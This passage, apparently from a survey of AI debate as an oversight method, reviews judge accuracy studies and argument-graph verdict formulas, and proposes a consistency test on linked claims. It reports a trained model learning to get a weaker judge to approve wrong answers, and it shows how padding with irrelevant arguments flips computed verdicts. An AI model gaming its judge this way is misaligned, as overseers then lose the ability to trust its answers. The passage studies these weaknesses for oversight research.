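Since one of the two proposed answers was always right, picking between them at random would score 50%, about the same as debate. Always choosing the answer of the more accurate consultant in each pair would score about 65%, slightly better than disagreement resolution, but a judge would not know in advance which consultant that was. The judge also contributed little to disagreement resolution. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. Many of these answers were wrong, even though the consultants no longer contradicted each other. Jiang and colleagues assume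 that the consultants are broadly honest, whereas debate is supposed to work when one debater is not.

People seem to gain more from debate than some AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 people and debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar technologies. In the basic version, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among AI judges given no instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The judge also mattered in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), where results in debates on common misconceptions improved with the judge's general ability but hardly changed with the debaters'.

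Debate can also improve the model that it trains. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to get the judge to approve wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With an opponent, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The result depended on a word limit for the opponent, because without one the opponent won almost every debate by writing at length.

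None of these experiments counted contradictions among verdicts on logically related claims. The study of human judges came closest. After reading a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, some participants answered a different question whose answer also depended on whether such aircraft had ever been in service. These participants were right 58% of the time, with a confidence interval of 49% to 67%. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the interval includes chance. Each person also gave only one verdict after the debate, so the study could not test whether a person's verdicts contradicted each other.

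Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' design could measure one kind of inconsistency without new debates. In an example they use to explain their score, a judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The two answers can't both be true, so the probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.4. Across two separate runs, the judge would therefore rate each answer more likely true than not. The benchmark reports the difference between the two probabilities. Adding them as well would measure how much the judge believes whoever is speaking.

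*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* uses a similar constraint on debaters. When a model debates a copy of itself, each side should give itself a 50% chance of winning, so higher estimates show overconfidence even if nobody knows who argued better.

### Verdicts computed from argument graphs

Another approach uses language models to supply the arguments and a formula to compute the verdict. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) ask a model for arguments that support or attack a claim, then for arguments about those arguments. These form a tree with the claim at its root. The model gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1, which a formula then adjusts based on the arguments that support or attack it.

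The formula first combines an argument's supporters. If their strengths are s₁, s₂ and so on, their joint strength is s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and the joint strength a of the attackers comes out the same way. An argument with base score b then has the strength:

- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if the supporters are at least as strong as the attackers;
- b − b(a − s) if the attackers are stronger.

Freedman and colleagues call a claim true if its strength is above 0.5. On three sets of factual questions, their method was about as accurate as asking the model directly or letting it reason step by step. Its advantage is that the tree determines the verdict, so a user who disagrees can add an argument or change a score and see the effect.

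This formula guarantees one kind of consistency. If a claim and its negation both have base scores of 0.5 and the same arguments with the same scores, but with supporters and attackers swapped, their strengths add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.5. A model that builds each tree separately may produce different arguments or scores, in which case the guarantee does not apply. Both strengths can also equal 0.5. *MArgE* (2025), which combines trees from several models, describes the rule as accepting claims with a strength of at least 0.5, which would accept both a claim and its negation if they had neutral base scores and no arguments on either side. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) adds a third verdict, "uncertain", and trains models both to generate arguments and to score them.

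Nothing in the formula corresponds to closure, because it treats each claim as a single unit and doesn't connect the trees for p and p → q with the tree for q. Correcting an argument in one tree also leaves the others unchanged. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) tries to let people contest a system's general reasoning as well as its individual decisions.

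A single missed attack can reverse a verdict. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has one supporter of strength 0.8. The claim's strength is then 0.9, so it counts as true. If the model had also generated an attacker of strength 0.9, the claim would have dropped to 0.45 and counted as false. A reply of strength 0.5 to that attacker would have halved the attacker's strength and brought the claim back up to about 0.68.

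Padding can do the same. With a single attacker of strength 0.6, the claim has a strength of 0.2. Adding three irrelevant arguments as supporters, each scored at 0.3 by the model, gives a joint support of 0.66 and raises the claim to 0.53, which changes the verdict to true. An argument with no link to the claim would not affect its strength, but the model creates every argument in these trees as a supporter or attacker, so even irrelevant ones are linked.

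A system with ASPIC+ as its back end offers stronger guarantees. The language model translates text into premises, rules and preferences, and a program builds the arguments and computes what to accept. If the rules meet the conditions of Modgil and Prakken's theorem and the program builds every argument, the output is closed and consistent. Cramer and Friese's system would also satisfy the two non-contamination postulates. The program also supplies some of the arguments that a debater might overlook, and in the car park example it would derive Z from the two conditionals. But it cannot supply missing information, such as the fact that John and Jan fell out years ago.

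The guarantees cover the translated text, which may not match the original. Suppose a notice reads "Only staff may use the car park", and the model translates this as "All staff use the car park". From the premise that Tom is on the staff, the program correctly concludes that he uses the car park. Every postulate holds, even though the notice doesn't contain that rule. A translation can also turn a default into a strict rule, whose conclusion can't be attacked directly.

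*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models handle ASPIC+. The benchmark has 1,440 problems across twelve tasks, including translating simplified English into rules, working out which claims to accept, and finding a counterargument. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completely solved 45% of the problems, including 57.5% of the structurally simplest third and 35% of the most complex third. Qwen3.5 27B solved 39%. Training raised a much smaller Qwen model's score on new problems from 20% to 53%.

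These figures support using a model to translate the arguments and a program to work out which claims to accept. Models that translated well were often unreliable at the second task, which a program can do exactly. Deveci and colleagues compared their program with an independently written one on 11,400 theories, and the two agreed every time on which claims to accept. Translation remains the weak point, especially because debaters don't argue in simplified English and have an interest in how their words are translated.

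### A test with linked claims

The experiments so far have not measured how often verdicts violate the postulates, though this would not be hard to do. A laboratory could start with sets of four claims: p, p → q, q and ¬q. In a set about software, p might be "this function always returns a sorted list", and q "the search routine that uses the list finds every item in it". Each claim would get its own debate, with the same judge and rules and no memory of the other debates. Programs are a good subject because the laboratory can often establish the right answers separately and see how closely violations correlate with errors. ArgGYM's generators could supply artificial sets whose answers a program has already computed.

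If a loss means only that a claim is undecided, the violations to count are:

| Result | Postulate violated |
|---|---|
| q and ¬q both win | Direct and indirect consistency |
| p, p → q and ¬q win, but q loses | Closure and indirect consistency |
| p and p → q win, but q and ¬q both lose | Closure |
| A verdict changes when unrelated material is added | Non-interference |

The first three rows cover 6 of the 16 possible combinations of wins and losses, so a judge who tossed a coin for each claim would violate a postulate in 37.5% of the sets. If a loss means that a claim is false, only four combinations are logically possible, because the truth or falsity of p and q determines the other two claims. Coin tosses would then fail 75% of the time.

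To test non-interference, the laboratory would give both debaters true facts about an unrelated program and keep the debate the same length. It would also have to rerun some debates unchanged. If 8% of verdicts change in these identical reruns, only a rate above 8% with the added facts would count against the protocol.

Running everything at several budgets, such as one, three and six rounds, would help separate the causes. Closure failures that disappear in longer debates probably come from the limit on length. Contradictions that remain suggest the debaters keep missing the same flaw or the judge's standards conflict. The laboratory could then show the judge the winning claims together with a falsum argument and ask which claim to withdraw. Longer debates might produce more contradictions at first, as further reasoning did in the car park example.

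With 300 sets, three budgets and two versions of the material, the test would take 7,200 debates, or 14,400 if each ran twice. That is practical with AI judges, since the study of human and AI judges collected more than 75,000 AI decisions. If 5% of the 300 sets violated a postulate in one condition, the true rate would probably be between about 3% and 8%. If none did, the true rate would probably be below 1%.

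The share of errors such a test would catch depends on how the errors arise. Suppose p and q are both true, a losing claim is taken to be false, and each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 34% of the sets of verdicts would then contain an error, and the test would flag 78% of those. But if the judge wrongly believes that the function sorts its output and applies that belief consistently in every debate, p, p → q and q all win and ¬q loses, so the test flags nothing.
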